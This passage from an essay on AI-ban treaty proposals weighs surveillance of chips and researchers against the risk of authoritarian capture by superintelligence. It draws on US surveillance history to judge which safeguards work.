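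This is a convincing defence of inspecting chip factories and data centres. It doesn't cover the MIRI proposals for interviews, employment tracking and informants, which Plan A's chip rules don't require. Existing surveillance is also a poor reason to add more, since many people who dislike Plan A dislike the current rules too.

The comparison with cocaine may also be closer than Alexander suggests. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, worth roughly $3 billion to $30 billion. They propose watching the black market and chip-repair shops, and having police pose as buyers and sellers. Tighter limits would make illegal chips more valuable and give police more reason to use these methods.

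Séb Krier objects more broadly that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research is permissible. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which quotes this objection, replies that the deal proposed in Plan A creates no global central planner. That answers part of his objection, but officials would still have the power to forbid particular algorithms.

### Which path carries the greater risk of tyranny?

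Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more than their treaty does, because the winner could gain unrivalled military and economic power with little public oversight. A ban would give societies time to build institutions that could control such power, and would also stop governments from developing superintelligence themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website. They point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They think a ban adopted now need not intrude on ordinary people more than nuclear controls do. But they suggest that if progress continues, a laptop might be enough for serious AI development in ten years.

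A commenter on *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* objects that a ban would give governments the means to prohibit any artificial minds they dislike, when access to those minds will be the most important resource on earth. If the ban later failed, a government could have both superintelligence and a system already in place to monitor the people most able to resist it.

Suppose, for illustration only, that without a ban, superintelligence has a 20% chance of leading to permanent authoritarian rule, and that a ban has a 50% chance of preventing superintelligence. The table treats the two dangers as independent.

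| Risk from the monitoring itself | Risk from superintelligence if the ban fails | Total risk with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 14.5% |
| 15% | 20% | 23.5% |
| 5% | 40% | 24% |

The ban reduces the total risk only in the first row. In the last row, the monitoring system is fairly safe by itself but doubles the danger from a superintelligence built later. MIRI's argument is therefore strongest if the ban is likely to last and the monitoring stays limited. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, but limiting the monitoring of people would improve the odds in every row.

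### Have safeguards worked before?

Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, control by several countries, and transparency. Courts and expiry dates could also help. Such safeguards have a mixed record in the United States, and their record is worst for secret intelligence work.

Governments can interpret narrowly worded surveillance laws broadly. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress let investigators demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government used this power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, with a secret court's approval from 2006. The public learned the details from a leak in 2013. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never allowed the programme, and Congress ended it that year.

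Court approval is a limited safeguard when judges hear only the government's side. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 surveillance requests between 1979 and 2012, although officials changed some requests after judges raised concerns. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. This check would be stronger if an independent lawyer argued against each request.

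Expiry dates have been slow to end surveillance powers. Congress set end dates for 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The power used to justify the NSA's bulk collection of phone records lapsed in 2020. The MIRI draft has no end date. Governments would review it every three years, but the monitoring would continue unless the United States and China agreed to change it.

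International inspections have also served as cover for spying. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US agents had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence. Transparency would help expose such abuse, but Scher and colleagues also suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence agencies that forbids passing on shared information without the source's permission. They note that the rule can keep information even from oversight bodies.

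Safeguards on facility inspections have a better record. The United States has had resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and neither nuclear nor meat inspection has become a means of watching the public. The inspectors' work is visible, the owners know the rules, and the inspectors have little reason to monitor anyone outside the facility.

The MIRI draft could better protect researchers' civil liberties by relying on chip inspections wherever possible and requiring a judge's approval before officials monitor a particular researcher. Each approval could expire after a year unless officials produced new evidence. Researchers could also have the right to a lawyer in interviews. Only governments can use the draft's dispute procedure, so researchers could be given the right to challenge monitoring in court. These protections would make secret research harder to find, especially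 if it needed only a few chips.
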